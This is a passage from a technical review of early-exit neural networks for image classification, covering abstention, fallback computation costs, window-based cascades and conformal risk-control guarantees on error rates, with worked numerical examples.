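Other results also suggest that extra signals help most when MSP is weak. In Ghanathe and Wilton's tests on clean and corrupted pictures, averaging the heads with the final output raised AUROC for misclassified digits from 0.75 to 0.85, but on CIFAR-10 only from 0.84 to 0.85. The gain was larger when digit networks received pictures of clothing. The plain network was nearly always more confident about the clothing than about digits it classified correctly, so its AUROC was only 0.07, while the average of the heads reached 0.85. Some of these gains may not come from the heads' ability to detect errors, because the averaged network was also a better classifier and made different mistakes.

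Shin and Kim call this pattern the headroom law. They combined MSP with a measure of how unusual a picture's last-layer features are for its predicted class, after removing the directions in which the features vary most. For two versions of one vision transformer, AUROC rose by 0.004 for the version with the weaker MSP and by 0.001 for the other. But a weak MSP isn't sufficient for a large gain. On two convolutional networks for CIFAR-100, MSP averaged only 0.79 across corrupted pictures, yet the gains were just 0.004 and 0.001. The extra signal helped little there because it scored only 0.55 to 0.57 on its own.

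Disagreement between layers doesn't guarantee a useful signal. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that predictions change more independently from layer to layer in ordinary classifiers than in CLIP, but combining layers helped CLIP more.

Adding a signal can also make detection worse. Gogulapati trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and combined MSP and entropy with the distance between a picture's features and the average for its predicted class. MSP alone had an AUROC of 0.923, MSP with entropy 0.924, and all three signals 0.881. The three-signal model could have kept the higher score by giving the distance no weight, but it learned its weights from only 1,000 pictures, 76 of them errors. It used logistic regression, which finds the weights that make the observed errors most probable, and these may not give the best ranking. The distance was also crude because each class average came from fewer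 than 100 pictures. These results come from a single training run, but heads trained on few pictures could have the same problem.

Instead of blending the signals, a system can give each its own threshold. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns a label only if one score suggests that the picture is familiar and another suggests that the label is right. Adding an OOD score to MSP helped considerably with pictures very unlike the training data, but little with new classes that resembled the known ones. One of the paper's measures somewhat overstates the benefit because it reports the best result over all pairs of thresholds. One threshold can always be set to accept everything, so two scores can never do worse than one on this measure.

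### What a fair test needs

Existing comparisons of auxiliary heads with the final softmax score could be improved. Kaya and colleagues did not compare confusion and confidence at matched thresholds, and SelfChecker's published comparison does not include a plain threshold on maximum softmax probability (MSP). Chen and colleagues' design is a better starting point because it evaluates both methods on the same frozen network.

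The next step is to fit two combined scores on the same pictures, one with the heads and one without. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses this method for a different signal. It fits a logistic model to the classifier's confidence and to how much its output varies when the picture is slightly altered, then adds the new signal and reports the change in AUROC and AURC. For heads, the model without them should include the full final output. Otherwise, the heads may appear to add information that the final output already contained.

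Experimenters should set thresholds on separate validation images and compare selective risk at equal coverage. If a vote allows only a few coverage levels, they can adjust the MSP threshold to match each one.

Several training runs are also necessary, because the differences between methods are often small. In Weiss and colleagues' benchmark, the standard deviation of AUROC between runs averaged 0.015. An average over five runs therefore has a standard error of about 0.007, which is larger than any gain Shin and Kim found on CIFAR-100. Testing both methods on the same five backbones helps, because much of the variation affects both and cancels out.

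Misclassified and OOD images need separate results, because detection of one can improve while detection of the other gets worse. Li and colleagues give an example with two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, which pastes parts of images into each other. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD, but MSP was worse at ranking its CIFAR-100 errors below its correct predictions. A single score for errors and OOD images together would depend on how many digits the experimenter included.

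## How much computation is left to save once abstentions are paid for?

Early exits still save computation after abstentions if the fallback uses little computation or the system rarely needs it. In the tests by Aketi and colleagues, the savings on CIFAR-10 could offset a fallback that uses two to four times as much computation as the backbone. On CIFAR-100, they could not offset even a second network the size of the backbone.

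Using an early-exit head to decide when to abstain conflicts with using it to save computation. To compare the head's label with the final output, a system has to run the whole network, which saves nothing on that image. If it stops at the head, it skips the remaining layers but can't make the comparison.

### The average cost of a picture

It is simplest to count in full passes, where running the backbone once costs 1. Let sₖ be the share of pictures that stop at exit k, cₖ the cost of reaching that exit, A the abstention rate and F the cost of the fallback. Then

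average cost = Σₖ sₖcₖ + A · F

A picture that gets "no decision" counts in both terms, because the network has already spent computation on it before the fallback starts. The saving before abstentions is S = 1 − Σₖ sₖcₖ. The system breaks even when A · F = S, so the highest fallback cost it can afford is

F = S / A

Suppose half the images stop at a head that takes 0.4 of a full pass to reach, and the rest take a full pass. The network then uses an average of 0.7 full passes per image, a saving of 0.3. If the system abstains on 10% of images and sends them to a fallback that uses as much computation as three full passes, the fallback adds an average of 0.3 per image and cancels the saving.

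Here is the same calculation for the relevant-feature heads. The last column assumes that the fallback is another network of the same size:

| Dataset | Backbone | FLOPs saved | Abstention rate | Break-even fallback cost | Average cost with a same-size fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 33% | 9.09% | 3.6 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 18% | 8.07% | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 12% | 17.67% | 0.7 | 1.06 |
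| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 6% | 20.98% | 0.3 | 1.15 |

On Tiny ImageNet the system abstained on 42% of pictures, so it would have to save more than 42% of the computation to make up for running a same-size fallback on them. Aketi and colleagues report no FLOPs for that test, but such a large saving is very unlikely with heads on layers 15 and 16 of an 18-layer network.

Harder tasks save less computation because they cause more abstentions and need deeper heads. On ResNet-34, 88% of CIFAR-100 pictures stopped at the heads, but the total saving was only 6%, so reaching the heads must take about 93% of the computation of a full pass. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the same reasoning gives about 63%.

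Published savings usually exclude the computation used by the fallback. SPEED reports a 2.05-fold speed-up with abstention on 14% of inputs, a saving that would be cancelled out if the fallback used about 3.7 full passes per abstention. MOOD's 22% saving also excludes the fallback for the images it rejects.

### Is it worth stopping when the heads disagree?

Stopping at a disagreement contributes little to the total saving. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it saves about 37% of a full pass on each disputed image. Even if every abstention happened at the heads, these early stops would account for only 3.4 of the 33 percentage points saved. On ResNet-34, they would account for at most 1.4 of the 6 points.

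Running the remaining layers is therefore the available fallback that takes the least computation. A system could run them on every disputed picture and still save nearly 30% of the computation on the CIFAR-10 VGG-16. This would be useful because the backbone classified most of these pictures correctly. The system would still need a rule, such as an MSP threshold, for deciding which of the final labels to trust. Aketi and colleagues did not test this variant.

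The break-even cost also compares the heads with a backbone that labels every picture. Someone who wants abstention would more likely compare them with an MSP threshold, which always needs a full pass and also has to pay for its fallback. At the same false-abstention rate, the two methods compare as follows on 10,000 pictures:

| Backbone and dataset | Wrong labels: heads | Wrong labels: MSP | Extra full passes for MSP | Extra fallback calls for MSP |
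|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 448 | 339 | 3,300 | about 100 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 1,230 | 909 | 600 | about 290 |

For each additional wrong label it prevents, MSP uses one fallback call plus about 30 full passes on CIFAR-10 or about two on CIFAR-100. The heads may be a reasonable choice at the CIFAR-10 rate if wrong labels do little harm, but it is hard to think of an application where they would be at the CIFAR-100 rate.

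### Spending computation near the boundary

An ordinary early-exit system keeps computing whenever it is unsure of the label. Xia and Bouganis (2023) argue in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* that this wastes computation if the system can abstain. More computation is unlikely to change the outcome for an image with very low confidence, because the system will probably abstain anyway. It is most likely to matter for images close to the boundary between accepting and abstaining.

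They therefore use two thresholds, one on each side of that boundary. The system labels a picture at once if its confidence is above the upper threshold and abstains at once if it is below the lower one. Only the pictures in between, in the *window*, go on to the next stage. Here are four invented pictures for a system with two networks, a boundary at 0.70 and a window from 0.60 to 0.80:

| Picture | Confidence of first network | Average confidence of both | Result |
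|---|---|---|---|
| Horse in a standard pose | 0.97 | not computed | labels at once |
| Horse behind a fence | 0.76 | 0.65 | abstains after the second network |
| Horse from a rare viewpoint | 0.66 | 0.82 | labels after the second network |
| Blurred horse | 0.30 | not computed | abstains at once |

A single threshold can use as much computation as a window and achieve less. Suppose the system ranks 1,000 pictures by confidence and accepts the top 600. If it sends the 200 least confident pictures to the second network, it sends numbers 801 to 1,000, which are far below the acceptance boundary. A window around the boundary sends numbers 501 to 700. Both rules use an average of 1.2 full passes per picture, but only with the window does the second network recheck the close decisions.

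Xia and Bouganis tested a pair of EfficientNets on ImageNet. With a single threshold, coverage at 5% selective risk hardly improved until the first network passed on so many images that they included those near the boundary between answering and abstaining. With a window around that boundary, coverage improved almost as soon as the first network passed any images on. A pair of EfficientNet-B2 networks using the window had about the same coverage at 5% risk as one larger EfficientNet-B4, with less than 30% of the computation.

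They also measured running time. These are their results for ResNet-50, with computation in billions of multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), each of which is one multiplication and one addition:

| System | Coverage at 5% risk | MACs | Time per picture on a CPU | Pictures per second on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.2% | 4.09 | 39.7 ms | 826 |
| Two networks for every picture | 57.5% | 8.18 | 84.2 ms | 439 |
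| Two networks with a window | 57.0% | 4.91 | 50.6 ms | 687 |

The window keeps most of the second network's benefit while using 20% more computation than a single network. It reduces abstentions by 2.8 points at the same selective risk, so the extra computation is worthwhile if avoiding one use of the fallback is worth more than about seven full passes. Measured in CPU time, the threshold is closer to ten. The method is therefore better suited to an expensive fallback, such as a person, than to a somewhat larger network.

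The stages in these main tests are complete networks, trained separately from different random starting points. Xia and Bouganis also tested exits within a single network. They applied windows to an MSDNet trained on ImageNet, first between its third and fifth exits and then across its second, third and fifth. They did the same with two other early-exit designs, GFNet and the transformer-based DVT. In all three designs, windows gave a better trade-off between computation and selective classification than using the same exit for every picture. Xia and Bouganis did not report running times for these tests.

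The MSDNet tests left out the first exit. Abstaining immediately would be riskiest there, because low confidence may only mean that the classifier at that exit is weak. A window there would probably need a much lower bottom threshold, or none.

Unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs can also fall in the window in large numbers. In one test, Xia and Bouganis set the boundary to accept 95% of ImageNet pictures and chose a window that sent 15% of them to the second network. When half the pictures were OOD, about 50% of the mixture went to the second network, which implies that about 85% of the OOD pictures did. Average computation rose from 1.15 to 1.5 full passes per picture. Setting the window from the confidences of incoming pictures requires no labels and restored most of the efficiency, but the system has to collect enough recent pictures to detect the change.

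### Setting the rejection rates from a budget

*EERO* (Valade, Hebiri and Gay, 2024) calculates how many images each head should reject, given the computation available. Rejecting an image here means passing it to the next head. The final head must classify every image it receives, so the system never abstains.

With one head, the budget determines the answer. If the head costs c₁ to reach, a full pass costs c₂ and the average budget is b, the share of pictures that should stop at the head is

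ε = (c₂ − b) / (c₂ − c₁)

If an early exit takes 0.4 units of computation, the full network takes 1, and the budget is an average of 0.7 per picture, then ε is 0.3/0.6, or one half. The head then answers the half of the pictures on which it is most confident. The threshold is therefore the median confidence on a set of calibration pictures, which don't need labels. A small calibration set might put the threshold slightly too high and push the system over its budget, so the method raises the target share a little. With 1,000 calibration pictures, it would aim for 51.6% instead of 50%.

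With several heads, many combinations of shares fit the same budget. Valade and colleagues choose the one that minimises

Σₖ εₖRₖ + β Σₖ εₖ log(εₖ / πₖ)

while keeping Σₖ εₖcₖ within b. Rₖ is the error rate of head k, and πₖ is a starting share that favours cheap heads. The parameter β sets how strongly the solution stays near those starting shares. Without the second term, there would always be a best solution that used at most two of the outputs.

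Suppose the method assigns 30% of pictures to the first head, 30% to the second and 40% to the final output, which use 0.3, 0.6 and 1 times the computation of a full pass. The average is 0.09 + 0.18 + 0.40 = 0.67 of a full pass. The second head's threshold must accept the top 60% of calibration pictures, not the top 30%, because many of the pictures it scores highly will already have exited at the first head.

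On ImageNet, the method stayed within its budget with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and with MSDNet. On MSDNet, it was about as accurate as the network's original exit rule, which needs trial and error to meet a given budget. One weakness is that Rₖ is a head's error rate over all training pictures, but the head will answer only those it is confident about. An ideal rule with access to the true labels reached 89% accuracy on ConvNeXt with 60% of the full computation, well above what the method achieved.

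Treating the fallback as one more stage would be a simple way to add real abstention. Suppose 60% of pictures stop at a head that uses 0.4 of the computation of a full pass, 35% get a label after a full pass, and 5% go through a full pass and then to a fallback that uses five times as much computation as a full pass. The average is 0.24 + 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.89 of a full pass. Valade and colleagues did not test this, and its obvious drawback is that the budget would determine how many pictures the system can abstain on, however many of its labels are wrong. The system would also exceed its budget if the pictures became harder than the calibration set, because more of them would fall below the fixed thresholds.

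### What FLOPs leave out

A saving in FLOPs usually becomes a smaller saving in time and energy. The clearest recent measurements are in *Adaptive AI* (Crupi, Lamberti and colleagues, 2026), which tested a MobileNetV2 with four exits on a low-power chip. With a confidence threshold of 0.7, early exits reduced operations by 41%, latency by 29% and energy by 24%, and accuracy fell by less than one point. If such a system also abstained on 10% of pictures, the fallback would cancel the savings in operations at the equivalent of 4.1 full passes per abstention, but would cancel the savings in energy at only 2.4.

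On the chip's neural network accelerator, the gap between operations saved and time saved was largest at the first exit, which needed 11% of a full pass's operations but 45% of its time. On the chip's general-purpose cores, with the same 8-bit arithmetic, the first exit took only 29% of the time of a full pass. The accelerator apparently speeds up the later layers more than the early ones, so better hardware can make early exits less worthwhile.

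Sending a picture to a remote fallback may use more energy than classifying it on the device. Crupi and colleagues estimate that a long-range radio transmitter uses 2 millijoules to send a two-byte result, about as much as a full pass through their network. An uncompressed input picture is about 150,000 bytes. A battery-powered device that sent even a small share of its pictures to a server this way would probably use up all the energy it had saved by exiting early.

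Results on larger devices are less encouraging. In *A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI*, Fernandez, Valdes and colleagues (2026) added single early-exit heads to four frozen backbones and ran them on two Nvidia Jetson boards and a Raspberry Pi, processing one image at a time. With thresholds that preserved accuracy, the networks ran at between 0.76 and 1.12 times their original speed, and many became slower. In one test with ShuffleNet, a very small network, 37% of images exited early, but the average time per image still increased.

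The slowdown comes from the images that don't exit early, because they have to pass through both the exit head and the whole backbone. In the worst case, on ShuffleNet, they took 52% longer than in the plain network. Looser thresholds made ResNet-152 up to 2.24 times as fast, but its accuracy fell from 89% to 71%. Part of the overhead may come from the software. The standard file format that Fernandez and colleagues used could not represent the exit decision reliably, so they split each network into separate models and made the exit decision after one model finished and before the next began.

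The exit heads also use memory. They added less than 1% to the size of the ResNet-152 file, but one of them increased memory use on the Raspberry Pi from 420 to 557 megabytes. On the low-power chip, the three extra heads added only about 0.1 megabytes to a 2.5-megabyte network. A device that also stores its fallback model needs room for both models.

When a powerful graphics processor handles a single image, much of the time goes into starting each operation. In *CalexNet*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2025) measured several early-exit methods on a ResNet-18. At the same 40% reduction in FLOPs, the time per image ranged from 1.94 to 3.19 milliseconds, partly because some heads use more separate operations. With their own method, raising the reduction from 40% to 80% cut the remaining FLOPs by two-thirds, but cut time and energy by only about half.

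Batching images spreads the startup overhead across them, but images that exit early leave gaps in the batch. Xia and Bouganis avoided most of this inefficiency by running 256 images through the first network, then sending the uncertain ones to the second as a smaller batch. Throughput fell by 17%, as expected from 20% more computation. A single network with several exits would need to regroup the images at each one.

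Other methods may also save more energy than early exits. In *Lightweight Remote Sensing Scene Classification on Edge Devices*, a 2025 paper on classifying aerial and satellite images, early exits reduced energy use by 13% on a Jetson board, while training a smaller network to imitate a larger one reduced it by 48%. For hardware that hasn't been built yet, *Hardware-Algorithm Co-Optimization of Early-Exit Neural Networks for Multi-Core Edge Accelerators* (2025) measures computation by simulated energy and latency instead of FLOPs, including the energy and time needed to move data between cores and memory.

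### When the inputs change the cost

The shares in the computation formula depend on the pictures, so someone who can choose the pictures can also increase the computation. A picture requires the most computation when every head has low confidence in its prediction, so that the picture runs through the whole network and then goes to the fallback. A system with a response deadline must allow for that worst case, even if the average is much lower.

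Attacks designed to cause wrong labels can also reduce the computation saved. When Aketi and colleagues tested adversarial images on their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the share that stopped at the early-exit heads fell from 75% to 30%, and the saving in FLOPs fell from 18% to about 7%. An attack designed to increase computation could presumably reduce the saving further. A limit on fallback calls would cap the extra computation, but once the system reached it, ordinary images that needed the fallback would have to wait or go without an answer.

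## Can exit and abstention thresholds guarantee a limit on errors?

Exit and abstention thresholds can guarantee a limit on errors for images from the same source as those used to set the thresholds. This limit often applies to a measure other than selective risk. One method limits how many errors the exits add to the backbone's own, and others limit how often a list of possible labels omits the right one.

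### Why a good validation result is not enough

Suppose an engineer tests thresholds on 100 validation pictures and keeps the lowest one with an error rate of at most 5%. A threshold with a true error rate of 7% would pass this test 29% of the time. Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that the engineer keeps one that passed by luck. With 1,000 pictures, the chance that a single 7% threshold passes falls below 1%, but no number of pictures reduces it to zero.

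*Risk control* methods add a margin to allow for chance. SPEED's formula has no such margin, and EERO limits computation instead of errors. Risk control methods need a *calibration set* of labelled pictures not used in training or design. They also assume *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration pictures and the new picture is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition.

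*Conformal prediction* uses exchangeability to return a set of labels. It gives each label a score that is high when the label fits badly, such as 1 − p(c). With 99 calibration pictures, one sorts the scores of their true labels. The score of a new picture's true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. For n pictures and an allowed miss rate α, the cutoff is the kth smallest score, where

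k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The prediction set contains every label that scores no higher than the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.80, these are the classes with a probability of at least 0.20:

| Probabilities | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| Horse 0.95 | horse |
| Cat 0.55, dog 0.35 | cat, dog |
| Ten classes, none above 0.15 | empty |

Conformal researchers call the 90% "coverage", meaning the share of sets that contain the true label (label coverage), not the share of pictures that receive a label. A system that always returned every class would have perfect label coverage without ever giving an answer.

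### Limiting the errors that early exits add

Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, applied risk control to early-exit networks that always return a label. Their main measure is the performance gap:

R(λ) = E[error with exit threshold λ − error of the final output]

Each picture scores +1 if exiting early makes a right answer wrong, −1 if it makes a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap between the system's error rate and the full backbone's. If the backbone is wrong on 25% of pictures, limiting the gap to 5 percentage points allows the system to be wrong on 30%. Without labelled pictures, one can instead limit how often the system's answer differs from the final output.

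All heads share one threshold. The naive choice is the lowest λ whose measured gap R̂ is within the limit ε. The corrected rule requires

n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ ε

B is the largest possible loss, here 1, so the rule treats the new picture as the worst case. Here is an invented example with 100 calibration pictures and a limit of 5%:

| Threshold | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Measured gap | Corrected gap |
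|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 11 | 2 | 9% | 9.90% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 2 | 5% | 5.94% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1 | 4% | 4.95% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 1 | 1% | 1.98% |

The naive rule picks 0.70 and the corrected rule picks 0.80. If no threshold passes, every picture goes through the whole network.

The corrected rule is meant to hold on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can still give a bad threshold. A stricter version replaces the measured gap with an upper bound that holds with 90% probability. It also requires that bound to stay below ε at every higher threshold.

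Jazbec and colleagues tested both versions on ImageNet with MSDNet, an MSDNet trained to weight easy and hard pictures differently, and two newer designs, DViT and Dynamic Perceiver. The gap on test pictures, averaged over 100 random splits, stayed within the limit in every case. The table shows how much earlier MSDNet exited on average, compared with always using the last exit:

| Calibration pictures | Version | Limit of 1% | Limit of 5% |
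|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Average | 42% | 59% |
| 100 | 90% probability | 0% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Average | 47% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 90% probability | 33% | 56% |

The tests also included a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. With the stricter version and a 5-point limit on lost segmentation quality, this network exited about 35% earlier.

The proof for the average version has a gap because it assumes only that the average error never rises with the threshold. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse a case that meets this condition but in which the rule fails. Suppose 100 thresholds each have a true error rate of 10%, with independent errors, and only a threshold above them is safe. With 100 calibration pictures and a limit of 5%, each bad threshold has a 2.4% chance of passing. At least one passes 91% of the time, so the expected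 error rate is 9.1%.

Real thresholds are less prone to this failure because neighbouring ones mostly affect the same pictures. The stricter version also avoids it, since a threshold that passes by luck is accepted only if all the higher ones pass too, so it is the better choice if the guarantee matters. Aldirawi and colleagues' own bound for the average version adds a large margin to the limit. With 100 candidate thresholds and losses between 0 and 1, the margin is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration pictures and 1.8 points for 10,000.

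### Limiting errors among the answers

Selective risk is harder to control because raising the threshold can increase it. If 5 of 100 answers are wrong and a higher threshold withholds 10 correct answers, selective risk rises from 5% to 5.6%.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a wrong answer a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention α. The average loss is at most α exactly when selective risk is at most α. The system uses the lowest confidence threshold that meets this condition on the calibration set. The guarantee then needs an allowance for how unstable that threshold is:

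β = 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1)

K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when a single picture is left out. With α = 5%, 1,000 calibration pictures and an average K of 5, β is 0.95%. If the system answers 80% of pictures, selective risk is at most 5% + 0.95%/0.8, or about 6.2%. The paper adds β without dividing it by the share answered, but the division is needed to convert average loss into selective risk. In practice, the average K must be estimated from data, so the limit is only as reliable as that estimate.

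### When the network chooses its own exit

An error guarantee that holds for each head separately can fail once pictures exit at different heads. Suppose the second head would accept 600 of 1,000 calibration pictures and mislabel 30 of them, or 5%. In use, 450 of those 600 pictures exit at the first head, including only 6 of the 30 that the second head would mislabel. The second head therefore classifies the remaining 150 and gets 24 wrong, an error rate of 16%.

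*SAFE-KD* (Khazem, 2026) calibrates each head separately, and its theorem covers only a single head fixed in advance. The method still met a 5% error target in a test with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, where 4.8% of early exits were wrong, compared with 6.8% for hand-set confidence thresholds and 7.5% for hand-set entropy thresholds. However, the whole system was wrong on 17.7% of images because the final output had to label every image that didn't exit early.

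Prediction sets have the same problem. Habib and Shihab (2026), in *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit*, describe a worst case in which each head returns a single wrong label for a share α of the pictures and all labels for the rest, and no two heads are wrong on the same pictures. Each head alone misses the true label at the allowed rate α. But a system that stops at the first single label stops exactly where a head is wrong, so with L heads it misses at a rate of Lα, which is half of all pictures for five heads and α = 10%. In their tests on text classifiers, label coverage with separately calibrated heads was 81.4% instead of the intended 90%.

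One remedy is to divide α among the heads, but this needs a lot of calibration data. With 24 heads, 100 calibration images and α = 10%, the formula gives k = 101, but there are only 100 scores, so every set must contain every class.

### One cutoff for all the heads

Habib and Shihab instead calibrate one cutoff for the whole sequence of heads. They give each label its worst score so far:

Aₖ(x, c) = max over j ≤ k of rⱼ(x, c)

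Here rⱼ is the label's score at head j, by default −log pⱼ(c). They calculate the cutoff from the worst scores of the true labels across all the heads, including the final output. If the cutoff corresponds to a probability of 0.20, a label stays in the set only while every output has given it at least 0.20:

| Output | Cat | Dog | Deer | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | cat, dog, deer |
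| Head 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | cat, dog |
| Final output | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | cat |

Once a label drops out of the prediction set, it can't return, so every earlier set contains all the labels in the final one. Stopping early can therefore leave extra labels in the set, but it can't exclude the true label if the final set would have included it. It follows, as their theorem states, that if the final set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, so does the set the system returns.

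The theorem assumes that the data are exchangeable and that nobody changes the network, heads or scores after calibration. The stopping rule can't use the true label, but it can change at any time. For example, an operator could stop at two labels when the device is busy and wait for one label when it isn't, without recalibrating.

They tested this on CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer that had 24 exits, using 500 calibration pictures and stopping at four labels or fewer:

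| Method | Average labels per set | Time relative to a full run |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for all heads | 2.76 | 0.57 |
| MinSE, an existing way to choose among conformal sets | 3.18 | 0.65 |
| α divided among the heads | 4.05 | 0.78 |

The single cutoff had a label coverage of 90.2%, but the full network's top label alone was right on 93.6% of pictures, so the method saved time here without making the output more reliable. One weak head can also make the sets larger, because giving many true labels a low probability raises their worst scores and therefore the cutoff for every head. Habib and Shihab tested only transformers, so it is unclear how well the method works with the weaker early heads of convolutional networks.

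The 90% is again an average over calibration sets. On one text task with 100 calibration examples, label coverage averaged 90.5% but was only 84.1% with the worst calibration set.

### Reading a prediction set as an abstention

A simple rule is to answer if the set contains one label and abstain if it contains several or none. If it contains several, the system can also pass the short list to the fallback. Accuracy on the answered inputs can be lower than the label coverage of the sets. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, Habib and Shihab's method had a label coverage of 90.1% and returned a single label for 49% of questions. The other sets contained both labels, so they always included the right one. All the errors were therefore among the single labels, of which only 79.8% were right.

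A weaker limit does hold. Wrong single labels make up at most a share α of all pictures, so

selective risk ≤ α / share of pictures answered

To keep selective risk at 5% while answering 80% of pictures, α has to be 4%. Lowering α makes the sets larger, which usually reduces the share answered, so one has to check α and that share together.

An empty set means that every label scored worse than the cutoff. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) describes this as an abstention, while Habib and Shihab replace an empty final set with the full list of classes. Under the simple rule, the system abstains either way. For pictures of known classes, sets can be empty at most a share α of the time, because each empty set counts as a miss. Unfamiliar pictures are not guaranteed to produce empty sets. For example, a wolf that the network confidently classifies as a dog gets a set with one label.

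These limits also don't restrict how often a system gives up on images that later layers would have labelled correctly. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) controls this risk for language models that reason step by step. It sets one threshold for answering and another for giving up, and can limit the error from each separately. The second limit depends on how often later steps would have given the right answer, and abstaining at a head of an image classifier would require the same information about its later layers.

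### Using estimated accuracy as the threshold

*Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues, 2024) replaces the confidence threshold with a target accuracy. For each head, the method sorts validation pictures into 50 bins by confidence and records the accuracy in each bin. Suppose the target is 85% and a head classifies a picture with a confidence of 0.92. If the head was right on only 78% of the validation pictures in the bin containing 0.92, the picture continues through the network. This helps with overconfident heads, and the user sets one target accuracy instead of a separate threshold for each head.

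With this method, a large MSDNet reached 73.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 using no more computation than a small MSDNet that reached 71.2%. Mofakhami and colleagues say that the method ensures a lower bound on accuracy, but it includes no margin for sampling error. If a bin holds 20 pictures and 17 are classified correctly, the estimate of 85% has a standard error of 8 points. They reduce this error by averaging over pictures with similar confidence. However, later heads still receive a different mix of pictures from the one in their bins, and the final output always gives an answer, however low its accuracy.

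### Adjusting the threshold during use

Thresholds set in advance can become unsuitable when the inputs change. Bajpai and Hanawal's method, UAT, keeps adjusting the threshold without needing labels. It treats ten thresholds between 0.5 and 1 as the arms of a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in which a program learns which of several options pays best by trying them. For each input, it uses the threshold with the highest value of

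average reward + γ √(ln t / N)

Here t is the number of inputs so far, N is the number of times the program has used that threshold, and γ sets how much the program explores. The second term is larger for thresholds the program has rarely tried. The reward is the head's confidence multiplied by a reliability score, minus a small penalty for each layer used. A small trained layer estimates the reliability score from the head's class probabilities.

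One test measured how similar a model's captions for noisy pictures were to human captions. At the strongest noise level, the full model scored 128.6. UAT scored 125.5 and ran 1.81 times as fast, while the method from *Fast yet Safe* scored 116.9 and ran 1.68 times as fast. The tests covered language and vision-language tasks, not image classification, and UAT never abstains.

UAT's theorem assumes that the reliability score is close to the true chance that the prediction is right. A change in the inputs can break that assumption, and without labels the program can't detect when this happens. If the reliability score is too high on a new kind of image, the bandit will learn to exit early on images the classifier gets wrong.

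### Why the guarantees do not cover unfamiliar pictures

Guarantees based on exchangeability don't cover out-of-distribution inputs. The cutoff's guarantee assumes that a new image's score is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores, which may not hold for an image from a different source. If the image belongs to none of the known classes, no prediction set can contain its true label, and any answer is an error. These errors can push overall selective risk above the limit even when the guarantee holds for in-distribution images.

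A guarantee can still hold under some changes in the inputs. Habib and Shihab show that calibrating each group of inputs separately preserves label coverage when only the proportions of the groups change. Aldirawi and colleagues extend their bounds to other shifts by giving more weight to calibration pictures that resemble the new inputs, but this doesn't work if the calibration set contains no such pictures. Adding OOD examples to the calibration set, with abstention as the correct response, would extend a guarantee only to OOD pictures of the same kind, appearing in roughly the same proportion.
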